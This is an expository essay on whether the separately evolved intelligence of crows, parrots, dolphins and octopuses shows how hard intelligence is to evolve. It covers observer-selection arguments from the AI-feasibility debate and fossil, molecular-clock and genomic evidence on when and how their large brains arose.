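# Intelligent Birds, Octopuses and Dolphins as Evidence on How Hard Intelligence Is to Evolve

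## Why other intelligent animals bear on how hard intelligence is to evolve

Crows, parrots, octopuses and dolphins can all solve problems that most other animals cannot, and none of them is a close relative of humans. Their abilities bear on how hard, meaning how improbable, it is for intelligence to evolve. Intelligence is hard to evolve in this sense if, were natural selection to start again on many planets like the early Earth, an animal as intelligent as a human would appear on only a small share of them before they became uninhabitable. Nobody can run that experiment, and Earth has only one history. But within that history, several lineages evolved large brains and flexible behaviour separately from the line that led to humans, and they are the closest available thing to repeated trials.

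The difficulty of evolving intelligence affects guesses about how common intelligent life is in the universe and how hard it would be to build intelligence artificially. Much of the writing that treats other intelligent animals as evidence comes from people interested in artificial intelligence (AI).

### From evolution to engineering

The roboticist Hans Moravec began his 1976 essay about computers, *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, with a survey of intelligent animals. He found them among both vertebrates and molluscs, whose shared ancestor he thought resembled a hydra, with two layers of cells and a simple net of nerves. His mollusc example was a film of an octopus given a lobster in a corked fishbowl. The octopus probed the bowl, retreated to its den, came back, and finally wrapped its arms around the bowl and cork and pulled. For birds, he cited experiments on reversal learning,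 in which the rewarded choice switches and the animal has to switch with it. He reported that most birds did better at this than all mammals except the higher primates, using forebrain regions that he believed mammals lack. He also cited elephants that learn 500 commands, and dolphins, which he rated as good as people at many kinds of problem.

A fair amount of this rests on films and anecdotes, and some of it was wrong. Moravec dated the ancestor that whales share with humans to 30 million years ago, about a third of the age shown in the family tree he drew for the essay's later version, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978). But his inference doesn't depend on these details. He argued that evolution has no foresight and has to build everything out of cells, yet it produced intelligence more than once, so engineers should be confident of doing the same. He compared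 this to flight before the aeroplane, when birds, bats and insects had already shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible. In the 1978 version he argued more generally that if something has evolved naturally, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult.

Moravec thought a lack of computing power was holding AI back, writing that "with enough power anything will fly." He estimated that the computers of the day were about a million times less powerful than intelligent nervous systems, and he thought the electronics industry could close the gap in a decade.

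John McCarthy, who then directed Stanford's AI laboratory, responded in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a file dated seventeen days after the essay. He doubted that the existing ideas in AI would be enough for human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec had asked for. He also thought that the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. So for McCarthy the shortage was mainly one of ideas, though he allowed that the shortest path might well include Moravec's million-fold increase. He added that although animals think with networks of neurons, it does not follow that machines should, because evolution could never reach some possible designs.

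In his complaint, McCarthy questioned only a few of the animal stories (he found the idea of a battle of wits between sperm whales and giant squid "far out"), and he said he shared Moravec's general optimism. He did not ask whether evolution might have been lucky.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, did raise that possibility, in the course of putting the argument into its barest form:

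1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
3. So, unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long.

"AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" means within centuries. The second premise again rests on evolution's lack of foresight, since people who can plan should be able to match a blind process in much less time. Chalmers listed several ways to resist the argument, including the claim that evolution had needed "an enormous amount of luck". He responded by adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. Anyone who suspects extraordinary luck must then deny the first premise, which Chalmers thought remained plausible.

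In most settings this would be a reasonable way to deal with luck. If a stranger opens a combination lock on the first try, it is sensible to think they knew the combination. But the evolution of one's own species is a special case.

### Why our own ancestry is poor evidence

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) identified a premise that the argument's proponents had left unstated: if evolution produced human intelligence, then it was not hard for evolution to do so. They separated this from the claim that whatever is not hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers. That second claim requires some reason for optimism about engineers, which the fossil record cannot provide. To test the unstated premise, they described two scenarios.

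In the Non-hard Intelligence scenario, there are many simple, easily discovered ways of being intelligent, so a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours. Human-level intelligence then develops on most planets that have life. In the Hard Intelligence scenario, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them. Human-level intelligence therefore takes extraordinary luck to evolve, and it appears on only 1 in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life. The observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so under Hard Intelligence one would not expect a second civilisation anywhere a telescope could reach.

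Under both Non-hard Intelligence and Hard Intelligence, every civilisation that studies its own past discovers that intelligence evolved on its planet. Civilisations are extremely rare under Hard Intelligence, but the planets where intelligence failed to evolve have nobody on them to report it. This is an observer selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only situations containing observers can be observed. The observation "intelligence evolved here" has a probability of 100% in both scenarios, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

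The same difficulty applies to everything else that had to happen before humans could exist. Humans would find the origin of life, the first complex cells and the first nervous systems in their past even if each had been very unlikely.

If observers can exist without a trait, finding it on Earth is evidence about how common it is. Shulman and Bostrom's example is echolocation, the sonar of bats and dolphins. They use the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the rule that one should reason as if one were a random member of some class of actual observers. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% or on 100% of the planets that have observers like us. That person then learns that Earth has bats. The observation is 100 times more probable on the second hypothesis, so the odds move from 1:1 to 100:1, and the person should now be about 99% confident that echolocation is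 common. The same calculation provides no evidence about how common human-level intelligence is, because all planets with observers have it, whichever hypothesis is true.

In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, a set of slides from his time at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Shulman contrasts two views of Earth. The naive view treats it as a typical planet. The alternative, which he calls "SSA-civs", treats it as a random draw from the planets that have civilisations. A planet drawn this way will always have intelligent life, but it will have animals with sonar only if sonar is reasonably easy to evolve on such planets.

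This affects Moravec's comparison with flight. Humans do not descend from anything that flew, and people could have existed on an Earth without birds, bats or flying insects, so wings are fair evidence that flight is not very hard to evolve. Human intelligence is not fair evidence that intelligence is similarly easy to evolve, but the intelligence of a crow might be.

### The animals on the family tree

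Whether other intelligent animals bear on how hard intelligence is to evolve depends on how they are related to us. We can see this by tracing human ancestry back from the present and noting where other lineages join ours. Each junction is a last common ancestor, the most recent population from which both lineages descend.

The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived about 6 million years ago. Chimpanzees are clever, but that ancestor is so recent that both species may have inherited much of what chimpanzees can do from it. The ancestors we share with dolphins and elephants were small early mammals that lived roughly 90 to 100 million years ago. Despite its large brain, a dolphin is more closely related to a cow than to a human. Our last common ancestor with birds, including crows and parrots, lived about 300 million years ago, and Moravec described it as an early reptile. All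 mammals are on our side of that split, while turtles, lizards and crocodiles are on the birds' side.

The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived much earlier, at least 560 million years ago according to Shulman and Bostrom, who describe it as a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Earthworms and nematodes also descend from it. Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish are coleoids, the soft-bodied cephalopods, and their nearest relatives outside the cephalopods are animals such as clams and snails.

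Crows, parrots, dolphins and octopuses are not among our ancestors. If the ancestor that each group shares with us lacked advanced cognition, then the group evolved it separately from us, which is called convergent evolution. The four groups may not represent four independent origins, however. Crows and parrots share a bird ancestor that lived far more recently than 300 million years ago, and if that bird was already clever, the two groups should count as one origin.

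### The argument from convergence

Shulman and Bostrom reply to the selection effect by noting that, under SSA with human-level intelligences as the class of observers, an observer should expect to find that human-level intelligence, and every innovation required for it, evolved at least once among its own ancestors. But the selection effect gives the observer no reason to expect that any of these evolved a second time or in another lineage. Humans could still be here wondering how hard intelligence is to evolve if all cephalopods had stayed as simple as clams. A clever octopus is therefore the same kind of evidence as a bat's sonar.

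Octopuses have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles, and Shulman and Bostrom credit them with memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows make tools and use deception to protect their food stores. Elephants are comparable to the non-human great apes, according to a review they cite. Complex learning, memory and tool use therefore evolved from a wormlike ancestor both inside the human line and outside it. If evolving such abilities from a simple nervous system required an enormous fluke, we would expect to see them only once, in the line that led to observers like us. Seeing them several times is strong evidence that this step did not require such a fluke.

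The age of the last common ancestor an animal shares with humans matters because it determines how much of the evolution of intelligence happened separately in the two lineages. Elephants and humans both descend from an early mammal that already had a mammalian brain, so elephants show only that evolution could get from there to ape-like intelligence more than once in the last 100 million years. The common ancestor of crows and humans lived about 300 million years ago and already had a vertebrate brain, while that of octopuses and humans lived at least 560 million years ago and had almost no brain. Octopuses are therefore the most informative single case, provided that their abilities really are of the relevant kind.

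Shulman and Bostrom observe that a person's total credence in "intelligence is hard to evolve" is the sum of their credences in each particular way it could be hard, so ruling out some of those ways should lower the total. Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts out 50% confident that human-level intelligence is easy to evolve and divides the other 50% equally among three stages where the great difficulty might lie. The first stage runs up to the wormlike ancestor, the second from there to the level of a crow or an octopus, and the third from that level to a human. Suppose also that the evidence from animals completely rules out the second stage and leaves the relative odds of everything else unchanged. This removes one sixth of the original probability, so the credence in "hard" falls from 50% to two sixths out of five sixths, or 40%.

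A fall from 50% to 40% is modest. Someone who had placed nearly all the difficulty in the middle stretch would change their mind much more, and someone who had always thought language was the hard part would hardly change their mind at all. Shulman and Bostrom are also cautious, concluding that under SSA the evolutionary record as a whole offers a mixed picture and perhaps moderate support for the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve. The animals are evidence against extreme difficulty in the stretch between primitive nervous systems and complex brains. They do not rule out luck shared by all the lineages, or show whether a mind like a crow's could ever evolve into one like ours.

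### Three ways to read the evidence

A hard step is an evolutionary change whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable, and on most planets it never happens. Shulman uses this idea in his slides to set out three possibilities that remain if we accept that octopus, crow and elephant intelligence was fairly easy to reach from the wormlike ancestor.

- **Human-level intelligence is fairly easy.** Once a planet has animals with simple nervous systems, no further extraordinary luck is needed, and something like a human is a likely result.
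- **There is a hard step after crow level.** Evolution readily produces animals like crows, octopuses and chimpanzees, and then almost always stops there. Humans are the fluke.
- **The common ancestor was the lucky find.** The worm's nervous system happened to have an architecture that later evolution could extend with little trouble. Most planets with life never get such an architecture, and on Earth the octopus, the crow and the human all inherited it.

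A clever octopus is about what we would expect under all three possibilities, so we cannot distinguish between them from the animals alone. Shulman likewise concludes that, under SSA, the data change how evolvable we should think intelligence is, but the likelihood ratios are not extreme and the answer still depends on prior credences. Other kinds of evidence could separate the possibilities. If octopus and vertebrate brains turned out to work alike because of machinery inherited from their wormlike common ancestor, the lucky ancestor would become more plausible. If crows turned out to fall short of humans in some way that more brain tissue would not fix, a late hard step would become more plausible.

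The choice also matters for the engineering argument. Shulman suggests that the earlier a hard step came, the less it should worry someone trying to build AI. Engineers already have computers, so they don't need to reinvent multicellular life, and they can dissect and study the nervous systems of existing animals. A hard step between crow and human would be more worrying, because engineers would have to solve that part of the problem themselves.

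### Reasoners who hardly need the animals

All of this assumes SSA. The main rival approach adds the self-indication assumption (SIA), the rule that one's existence favours hypotheses on which more observers like oneself exist. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a story in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a separate numbered room. You are one of these people and do not yet know your room number. By SSA, heads and tails are equally likely, since on either outcome everyone is in your position. By SIA, tails is 100 times more likely, since it creates 100 times as many people in your position. If you then learn that your room is one of the first ten, SSA favours heads by 100 to 1, while SIA gives even odds.

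Under SIA, a person who began undecided between the two evolutionary scenarios should end up regarding non-hard Intelligence as 10<sup>1000</sup> times more likely, because it produces about 10<sup>1000</sup> times as many planets with observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if all the other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, this person should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve. Two facts qualify this conclusion slightly. Humans appeared some 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and there is no sign of aliens. If intelligence arose very quickly wherever there was life, few observers would observe both facts, so SIA favours intelligence that is fairly easy to evolve over intelligence that evolves very quickly.

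Octopuses and crows matter very little to this reasoning. They might help show just how easily intelligence evolves, but an SIA reasoner would reject Hard Intelligence even if humans were the only animals on Earth with substantial brains. Shulman calls this "almost an a priori argument", and he and Bostrom recognise that many people will find that objectionable. SIA also has stranger consequences. Anyone who thinks there is even a tiny chance that the world contains infinitely many observers like themselves must, after applying SIA, be certain that it does.

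Philosophers have not settled the dispute. *Alternatives to the self-indication assumption are doomed* (*Synthese*, 2024) argues that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the doomsday argument, which infers from a person's place in the order of human births that humanity will probably end relatively soon. Many people find that conclusion as hard to believe as anything that follows from SIA. The test that animals provide therefore matters mainly to people who reason by SSA, or who are unsure which rule is right and want to know what they should conclude without SIA.

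In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers wrote that he was fairly sympathetic to SIA. He also agreed that observer effects do not undercut the evidence from intelligence evolving separately in animals such as octopuses. But he still thought it best to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role, because of the selection effect and doubts about whether anyone could reproduce the complexity of evolution's long history. He rested the main case for AI on the prospect of emulating a human brain.

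## When large brains arose, from fossils and molecular clocks

The argument from convergence works only if crows, dolphins and octopuses became intelligent after their lineages split from ours. One way to check this is to date when they became intelligent. Intelligence leaves no fossils and brain tissue rarely does, so researchers date traits that tend to go with intelligence, usually a large brain.

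### Dating a trait that does not fossilise

The date when a lineage split from ours is only the earliest time it could have started evolving intelligence independently, and it may have become intelligent much later. The lineage that led to crows also led to turtles and lizards, and there is no reason to think it began with an unusually clever animal.

Comparing living species can narrow the range of possible dates. If every member of a group has a large brain and the group's nearest relatives do not, the simplest explanation is that large brains evolved after the group split from those relatives and before its own members split from one another. That explanation is wrong if several members evolved large brains independently. Even when it is right, the two splits can be more than a hundred million years apart.

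Biologists date such separations with molecular clocks. Two species that share an ancestor slowly accumulate differences in their DNA, so the number of differences is a rough measure of the time since they separated. Biologists use fossils to convert that number into years. Suppose fossils show that two species separated 20 million years ago, and their DNA now differs at 4 sites in every 100. If another pair differs at 2 sites in every 100, and its DNA changes at the same rate, that pair separated about 10 million years ago. Rates vary between lineages, so modern methods allow for this and give a range of dates. A misidentified fossil can still shift every date that depends on it.

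For animals with skulls, endocasts provide more direct evidence. An endocast is a cast of the space that held the brain. Some form naturally when sediment fills a skull and hardens. Palaeontologists used to make others by opening the skull, which is a problem when the fossil is the only specimen of its species. Since the 1990s, CT scanning has let them make digital casts without damaging the skull (Balanoff 2024, *Dinosaur palaeoneurology*).

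A cast records the shape of the brain cavity, which the brain may not fill. In living birds the brain fills nearly all of it, and *Novel neuroanatomical integration and scaling define avian brain shape evolution and development* (Watanabe, Balanoff and colleagues, 2021) treats bird casts as accurate stand-ins for brains. The fit varies more in mammals. *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans* (Waugh and Thewissen, 2021) found that the brain took up about 75% of the cavity in goats and 79% in a beluga, but only about a third in bowhead whales, where blood vessels, membranes and fluid filled the rest. The fit is also uncertain in extinct dinosaurs. Balanoff points out that a recent estimate of the number of neurons in *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which put it in the range of some primates, depends heavily on how closely its brain matched its skull.

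Octopuses have no skull. Their parts most likely to fossilize are the jaws, which form a beak of chitin (the material of insect shells) and carry no imprint of the brain.

### What EQ measures

Large animals tend to have large brains, so comparing brain sizes mostly ranks animals by body size. The psychologist Harry Jerison proposed the encephalization quotient (EQ) to correct for this. EQ is an animal's brain size divided by the size expected for its body size, so an EQ of 2 means a brain twice as large as expected.

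The expected size comes from a line fitted through some reference set of species, and the choice of species matters a great deal. Waugh and Thewissen use two formulas, in which *M* is body mass and both masses are in grams:

- **Even-toed hoofed mammals living on land**, such as goats, pigs and deer: expected brain mass = 0.36 × *M*<sup>0.56</sup>
- **All mammals:** expected brain mass = 0.055 × *M*<sup>0.75</sup>

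They estimate that *Dorudon atrox*, a whale that lived about 39 million years ago, weighed 1,023 kg and had a brain of 883 g. The first formula predicts a brain of about 840 g, for an EQ of 1.05. The second predicts about 1,770 g, for an EQ of 0.5. The whale's brain was therefore either slightly larger than expected or half the expected size, depending on the formula, so EQs from different studies may not be comparable. Waugh and Thewissen prefer the first formula for early whales because whales evolved from relatives of these hoofed mammals.

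EQ can also change when the brain doesn't. A bowhead whale's brain weighs about 3 kg, roughly twice as much as a human's, yet the bowhead's family has some of the lowest EQs of any mammals because its bodies are so large. When a lineage's bodies shrink, its EQ can rise without any growth in the brain. Balanoff writes that EQ is now out of favour as a measure of intelligence, and neuroscientists increasingly count neurons instead. But nobody can count neurons in a fossil, so relative brain size remains the main way to find out when a change began.

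### Birds

*Tempo and Pattern of Avian Brain Size Evolution* (Ksepka, Balanoff and colleagues, 2020) covers more than 2,000 species of birds and theropods, the dinosaur group from which birds descend. Only 12 of these species fall outside the group formed by the last common ancestor of all living birds and its descendants, so the evidence on early changes in brain size comes from few skulls.

Relative brain size had already risen before birds evolved. According to Balanoff, the last common ancestor of birds and troodontids, a group of small birdlike dinosaurs, had as large a brain for its body as the ancestor of all living birds. Brains were shrinking at the time, but bodies were shrinking faster. Ksepka and colleagues found no significant further increase in relative brain size when flight evolved. Balanoff suggests that selection may have favoured smaller bodies, perhaps as these animals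 moved into trees, and that the higher brain-to-body ratio was a by-product.

These animals did not yet have the brain of a modern bird, even if the proportions were similar. Watanabe and colleagues compared the shapes of casts from 37 recent bird species with casts from dinosaurs and *Archaeopteryx*, one of the earliest birds. The optic lobes, which process vision, and the cerebellum, which helps control movement, approached their modern form first. The cerebrum, which contains the areas that birds use for complex cognition, changed most after the time of *Archaeopteryx*. The change is hard to date more closely because so few complete casts from early birds exist.

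The next major shifts came soon after the K–Pg mass extinction, which ended the non-avian dinosaurs 66 million years ago. Ksepka and colleagues place these shifts in Neoaves, the group that includes all living birds except ostriches, chickens, ducks and their relatives. Several branches of Neoaves reached higher relative brain sizes, but again because their bodies shrank, so the rise is not good evidence of a sudden increase in intelligence.

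Parrots and corvids (crows, ravens, jays and magpies) later evolved the largest brains of any birds relative to body size. Ksepka and colleagues found that parrots did so mainly by becoming smaller, while corvids grew larger bodies and larger brains, with the brain changing faster, as also happened in the human lineage. A smaller body raises the ratio even if the brain doesn't grow, so the ratio alone is weaker evidence of when parrots gained mental ability than of when corvids did, though parrots may have gained just as much.

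*Complexity of avian evolution revealed by family-level genomes* (Stiller, Feng and colleagues, 2024) provides the best available dated family tree of birds. The tree draws on the genomes of 363 species in 218 families, 92% of all bird families, and its clock is calibrated with 187 fossil occurrences. Only two splits within Neoaves came before the extinction, the earlier about 67.4 million years ago (95% interval 66.2 to 68.9 million). All the later splits came after it, although the intervals for a couple of them extend to before the extinction.

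Parrots and songbirds, the group that includes crows, separated during this later period. The parrot line branched off before the common ancestor of all perching birds, which include songbirds, lived about 50.7 million years ago (48.3 to 53.0 million), so the last common ancestor of crows and parrots lived between about 66 and 51 million years ago. The two lines reached their large relative brain sizes in such different ways that much of the enlargement probably happened after they separated.

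The tree provides less decisive evidence about brain size. Stiller and colleagues report in their abstract that relative brain size increased sharply after the extinction, but in the body of the paper they describe an increase shortly before it, which apparently stopped soon afterwards. They reconstructed ancestral sizes from living birds, using measurements for 228 species and statistical estimates for the rest. This method may not be able to separate events so close together, so the fairest reading is that relative brain size was changing around the time of the extinction. The reconstruction is also uncertain for the last 25 million years, the period that matters most for crows, because the tree mostly lacks multiple species from the same family.

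Garcia-Porta, Sol and colleagues (2022), in *Niche expansion and adaptive divergence in the global radiation*, estimate that corvids began to diversify 18 to 22 million years ago and that *Corvus*, the genus of crows and ravens, began to diversify about 10 million years ago (range 8.8 to 11.3 million). They measured brain volume in 76 corvid species by filling skulls with tiny glass beads and converting the beads' weight to a volume. They then compared brain volume with the length of the thigh bone, a measure of body size. Their reconstruction shows a substantial rise in relative brain size at the origin of *Corvus*.

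The evidence for this last rise is suggestive but not strong. Crows and ravens had larger relative brains than other corvids, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). Three methods also detected no change in the rate at which relative brain size evolved within the family. Jays and magpies have large brains too. If corvids inherited most of their enlargement from a common ancestor, that part had happened by 18 to 22 million years ago, and relative brain size then rose a little more in *Corvus*.

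### Whales and dolphins

Whales, dolphins and porpoises, together called cetaceans, have a much better record of skulls than early birds do.

In the usual account, relative brain size in cetaceans jumped twice. The first came around 34 million years ago, at the boundary between the Eocene and Oligocene epochs, when toothed whales and baleen whales appeared. The second came in the middle Miocene, roughly 16 to 12 million years ago, with the origin of delphinoids, the group that contains dolphins, porpoises, belugas and narwhals. Much of this account comes from a dataset of fossil EQs that Lori Marino and colleagues published in 2004 and that later researchers kept reusing.

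Waugh and Thewissen noticed a problem with the first jump. EQ depends on body mass, which has to be estimated for fossil whales, and the method of estimating it changed at almost exactly the point where EQ seemed to jump. Researchers had mostly estimated the mass of Eocene whales from the vertebrae or body length, but for later whales they had nearly always used the width of the occipital condyles, the two knobs at the back of the skull that meet the neck.

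The body masses estimated for the later whales also appear to be too low. Researchers calculated them from condyle width, using an equation that, judging by its fit, was based largely on living delphinoids. Delphinoids have wide condyles for their weight compared with other cetaceans, so the equation underestimates the mass of other kinds of whale and makes their brains look too large for their bodies.

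*Albertocetus meffordorum*, a dolphin-like toothed whale from about 29 million years ago, shows how much the choice of body-mass equation can matter. *New records of the dolphin Albertocetus meffordorum* (Boessenecker, Ahmed and Geisler, 2017) describes a digital cast made from a specimen whose condyles measure 70.7 mm across. From that width, the older equation gives a body mass of about 51 kg, while Waugh and Thewissen's gives about 167 kg. For the same brain size, the heavier estimate cuts the EQ roughly in half. Boessenecker and colleagues had already noticed that estimating mass from the width of the skull across the cheekbones produced much heavier animals, and they checked their results against that method.

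Waugh and Thewissen re-estimated body masses on both sides of the boundary from condyle width, using an equation based on 27 living species. For fossil delphinoids, they kept the older figures, which probably suit that group better. They also revised the brain estimates to allow for the fluid and other tissue in the skull. The jump at 34 million years ago disappeared, and relative brain size instead rose about 5 million years earlier, at the origin of the basilosaurids, a family of fully aquatic whales that includes *Dorudon*.

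Waugh and Thewissen's estimates and the hoofed-mammal formula give EQs of about 0.5 for the three middle Eocene whales and about 0.8 to 1.2 for four late Eocene basilosaurid specimens. This difference was statistically significant, but the difference between basilosaurids and Oligocene toothed whales was not. Waugh and Thewissen conclude that the existing pattern can't support the idea that large brains arose together with echolocation or in response to a cooling climate.

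The study included only three species of middle Eocene whale, three of basilosaurid and four of Oligocene toothed whale, so a real increase at the boundary could easily fail to reach statistical significance. There are also no brain data for the two earliest families of whales. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the old pattern was partly an artefact than it is for a final date for the rise.

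The basilosaurid rise was modest. An EQ of about 1 brought these whales level with an ordinary hoofed mammal, still far below living dolphins. The later jump, in the delphinoids, is therefore more relevant to the argument from convergence, but Waugh and Thewissen did not test it. Living dolphins certainly have large brains, since anatomists can weigh them. The middle Miocene date for the jump is somewhat uncertain, however, because the main fossil dataset contains only five delphinoids.

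### Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish

For coleoids, molecular clocks have to do most of the work. Tanner, Fuchs and colleagues (2017), in *Molecular clocks indicate turnover and diversification of modern coleoid cephalopods*, compared 180 genes in 26 cephalopod species and a range of other molluscs and worms. They estimate that the last common ancestor of living coleoids lived in the Late Carboniferous or Permian, between about 320 and 250 million years ago. They date the lineages of the vampire squid and the finned "dumbo" octopuses to 242 million years ago, plus or minus 38 million. (The vampire squid, despite its name, is on the octopus side of the family.)

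The paper's dates are less clear for the finless octopuses, which include the common octopus and nearly all the octopus species tested for intelligence. The abstract puts their diversification in the Jurassic, which ended about 145 million years ago, but the results section puts their origin at about 100 million years ago, in the Cretaceous.

More recently, Yoshida, Tóth and colleagues (2025) used a similar timescale in *Giant genome of the vampire squid*, citing dates of about 422 million years ago for the split between coleoids and nautiluses and 260 to 235 million years ago for the split between the octopus and squid lines. They found that the vampire squid's genes are still partly arranged as they are in squid, which indicates that the ancestral coleoid had squid-like chromosomes and that many of these fused later in the octopus line. This shows that octopus genomes kept changing substantially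 after the octopus and squid lines separated, but it doesn't date the brain.

Nautiluses, which kept their external shells, have much simpler brains than coleoids (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish). If coleoids all inherited large brains from one ancestor, those brains arose after the split from nautiluses and before the octopus and squid lines parted, between about 420 and 235 million years ago. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that losing the shell may have driven the evolution of more sophisticated neural processing, because an unprotected animal has to react quickly and hide well. According to Tanner and colleagues, the octopus and squid lines reduced their internal shells independently, after they split. If brains grew as those shells shrank, the two lines may have evolved large brains separately and later than this range.

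For years, the oldest claimed octopus was *Pohlsepia mazonensis*, a fossil from Carboniferous rocks in Illinois more than 300 million years old. Early molecular clock studies used it for calibration and arrived at very ancient dates for coleoids. Tanner and colleagues already considered its identification dubious in 2017. In 2026, researchers found evidence of mouthparts and concluded that the fossil is most probably a decaying nautiloid, a relative of the living nautilus (Everything Dinosaur, *New Research Challenges Perceptions About Cretaceous Marine Ecosystems*, 2026). Without it, the oldest known octopus fossils are only about 100 million years old. Even if the fossil were an octopus, it would show only that the body plan is old, because it preserves no brain.

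### The giant octopuses of the Cretaceous

Ikegami, Mutterlose and colleagues (2026) claim to have found evidence of intelligence in octopus fossils. In *Earliest octopuses were giant top predators in Cretaceous oceans*, they examined 27 fossil jaws from Japan and Vancouver Island, between 100 and 72 million years old. Fifteen were already known. They found the other 12 by grinding rocks away in thin layers, photographing each layer and using an AI model to pick out the jaws in the images. They assigned the jaws to two species of finned octopus, *Nanaimoteuthis jeletzkyi* and *N. haggarti*.

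Ikegami and colleagues estimate that *N. jeletzkyi* reached a total length of 2.8 to 7.7 metres and *N. haggarti* 6.6 to 18.6 metres, based on the relation between jaw and body size in living finned octopuses. The largest jaws have chips, scratches and blunted tips, and have lost about a tenth of their length to wear. Young animals' jaws are sharp, and the rocks formed in quiet water that would not have battered the fossils, so the wear is good evidence that the adults regularly crushed shells or bones.

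The case for intelligence rests on the largest jaw of each species, where the right edge is more worn than the left. Ikegami and colleagues take this as a sign of lateralised behaviour, a preference for one side of the body. Because other research has linked lateralisation to a highly developed brain and cognition, they conclude that the earliest octopuses already had advanced intelligence.

Both steps have gaps. The uneven wear is described on only two jaws. If each octopus wore down one side at random, two jaws would still match half the time, so their agreement is weak evidence of a preference shared by the species. Uneven wear on one jaw also doesn't have to come from a habit. These animals bit hard enough to crack their own beaks, and an early break on one side could have changed how the rest of the edge wore down. A much better test would be to measure the asymmetry across all the worn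 adult jaws and compare it with wear in living octopuses whose side preferences are known.

A real side preference would still be weak evidence of intelligence, because animals without anything like a modern octopus's abilities, such as toads and honeybees, have side preferences too. The jaws would be strong evidence only if uneven wear were much more likely in an intelligent octopus than in an unintelligent one, and Ikegami and colleagues do not show that it is. Scientific American's *‘Kraken’ fossils show enormous, intelligent octopuses were top predators in Cretaceous seas* repeats the inference without quoting an outside scientist. We can learn a good deal from the jaws about the size and diet of Cretaceous octopuses, but they should hardly change anyone's estimate of when octopuses became intelligent.

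### The dates side by side

In the table below, "confidence" means confidence in when large brains arose, not in whether the living animals have them. The dates for the splits from the human line are the approximate ones from the previous section. The date for the octopus split fits Tanner and colleagues' molecular clock, which assumes that the common ancestor of molluscs and segmented worms lived about 565 million years ago, because the ancestor that molluscs share with humans must be older.

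| Group | Split from the human line (million years ago) | Likely date of large brains (million years ago) | Kind of evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrots | About 300 | After 66, with no closer date | Brain and body sizes of living and fossil birds, placed on a dated family tree | Moderate for the period, low for anything more exact |
| Crows and other corvids | About 300 | Probably by 22 to 18, with a possible further rise in *Corvus* about 10 | Brain volumes of recent species, placed on a dated family tree | Moderate for the family, low for the further rise |
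| Dolphins and their close relatives | About 90 to 100 | About 16 to 12, after an earlier and smaller rise in whales about 39 | Skull casts, with body mass estimated from bones | Low to moderate for both rises |
| Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish | At least 560 | Between 420 and 235 if they inherited large brains from one ancestor, later if they did not | Molecular clocks and comparison with nautiluses, with no casts of brains | Low |

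## How independent the origins are, from brains and genes

Two lineages can evolve intelligence separately and still have a lot in common, because each starts from the brain it inherited. Bird and bat wings are a similar case. Both are modified front legs inherited from an early land vertebrate, so they are homologous as limbs, meaning that they descend from the same part of a common ancestor. But they are convergent as wings, because that ancestor could not fly.

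Humans and octopuses both inherited neurons from their common ancestor, but probably not much of a brain. Humans and crows also inherited the general plan of the vertebrate brain, including a pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. Humans and dolphins inherited all of this plus a cortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the pallium in mammals. So octopuses are the most independent case and dolphins the least, with birds in between.

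### Octopuses

An octopus's brain sits between its eyes and surrounds its oesophagus. Elagoz, Van Dijck and colleagues (2024), in *Embryonic development of a centralised brain in coleoid cephalopods*, describe how it grows from several cords of nerve tissue, which join into a ring and develop into more than 30 lobes. A vertebrate brain grows from a single hollow tube along the embryo's back. One group of octopus lobes, the vertical lobe complex, is responsible for learning and memory. Elagoz and colleagues compare it to the limbic system of mammals, which has a similar function but evolved separately.

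An octopus has about 500 million neurons, more than any other invertebrate and roughly as many as a ferret has in its brain. About a third of them are in the octopus's brain, and most of the rest are in its arms. Each arm has its own nerve cord and can carry out much of a movement without detailed commands from the brain. The brain grows from about 200,000 neurons at hatching to about 200 million in adulthood, and biologists don't yet know where the new neurons come from.

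In *The octopus genome and the evolution of cephalopod neural and morphological novelties* (2015), Albertin, Simakov and colleagues found 168 protocadherin genes in the California two-spot octopus, more than twice as many as mammals have. Protocadherins are proteins on the surface of cells, and in mammals different combinations of them help a neuron distinguish its own branches from those of its neighbours. This gene family also expanded in vertebrates, through a separate series of duplications.

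*MicroRNAs are deeply linked to the emergence of the complex octopus brain* (Zolotarov, Fromm and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar parallel in microRNAs, short molecules that reduce how much protein a cell makes from particular genes. Coleoids gained many new microRNAs, most of them active in nervous tissue, and only vertebrates had comparable expansions.

The expansions of protocadherins and microRNAs happened after the octopus and vertebrate lines had separated, so they are evidence that complex brains evolved independently in the two. They are weaker evidence that a complex brain needs many of these molecules, because two lineages make a very small sample and nobody has shown that an octopus with fewer of them would learn less well.

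The octopus line also inherited a good deal, and the eye is the standard example. Octopuses and humans both have camera eyes, in which a lens focuses an image on a retina. But the human retina grows out of the brain, and its nerve fibres run across its front and leave through a blind spot. The octopus retina grows from the surface of the embryo, and its fibres leave from the back, so it has no blind spot. The common ancestor of octopuses and humans almost certainly had nothing better than simple light-sensitive patches, so the camera eye evolved twice.

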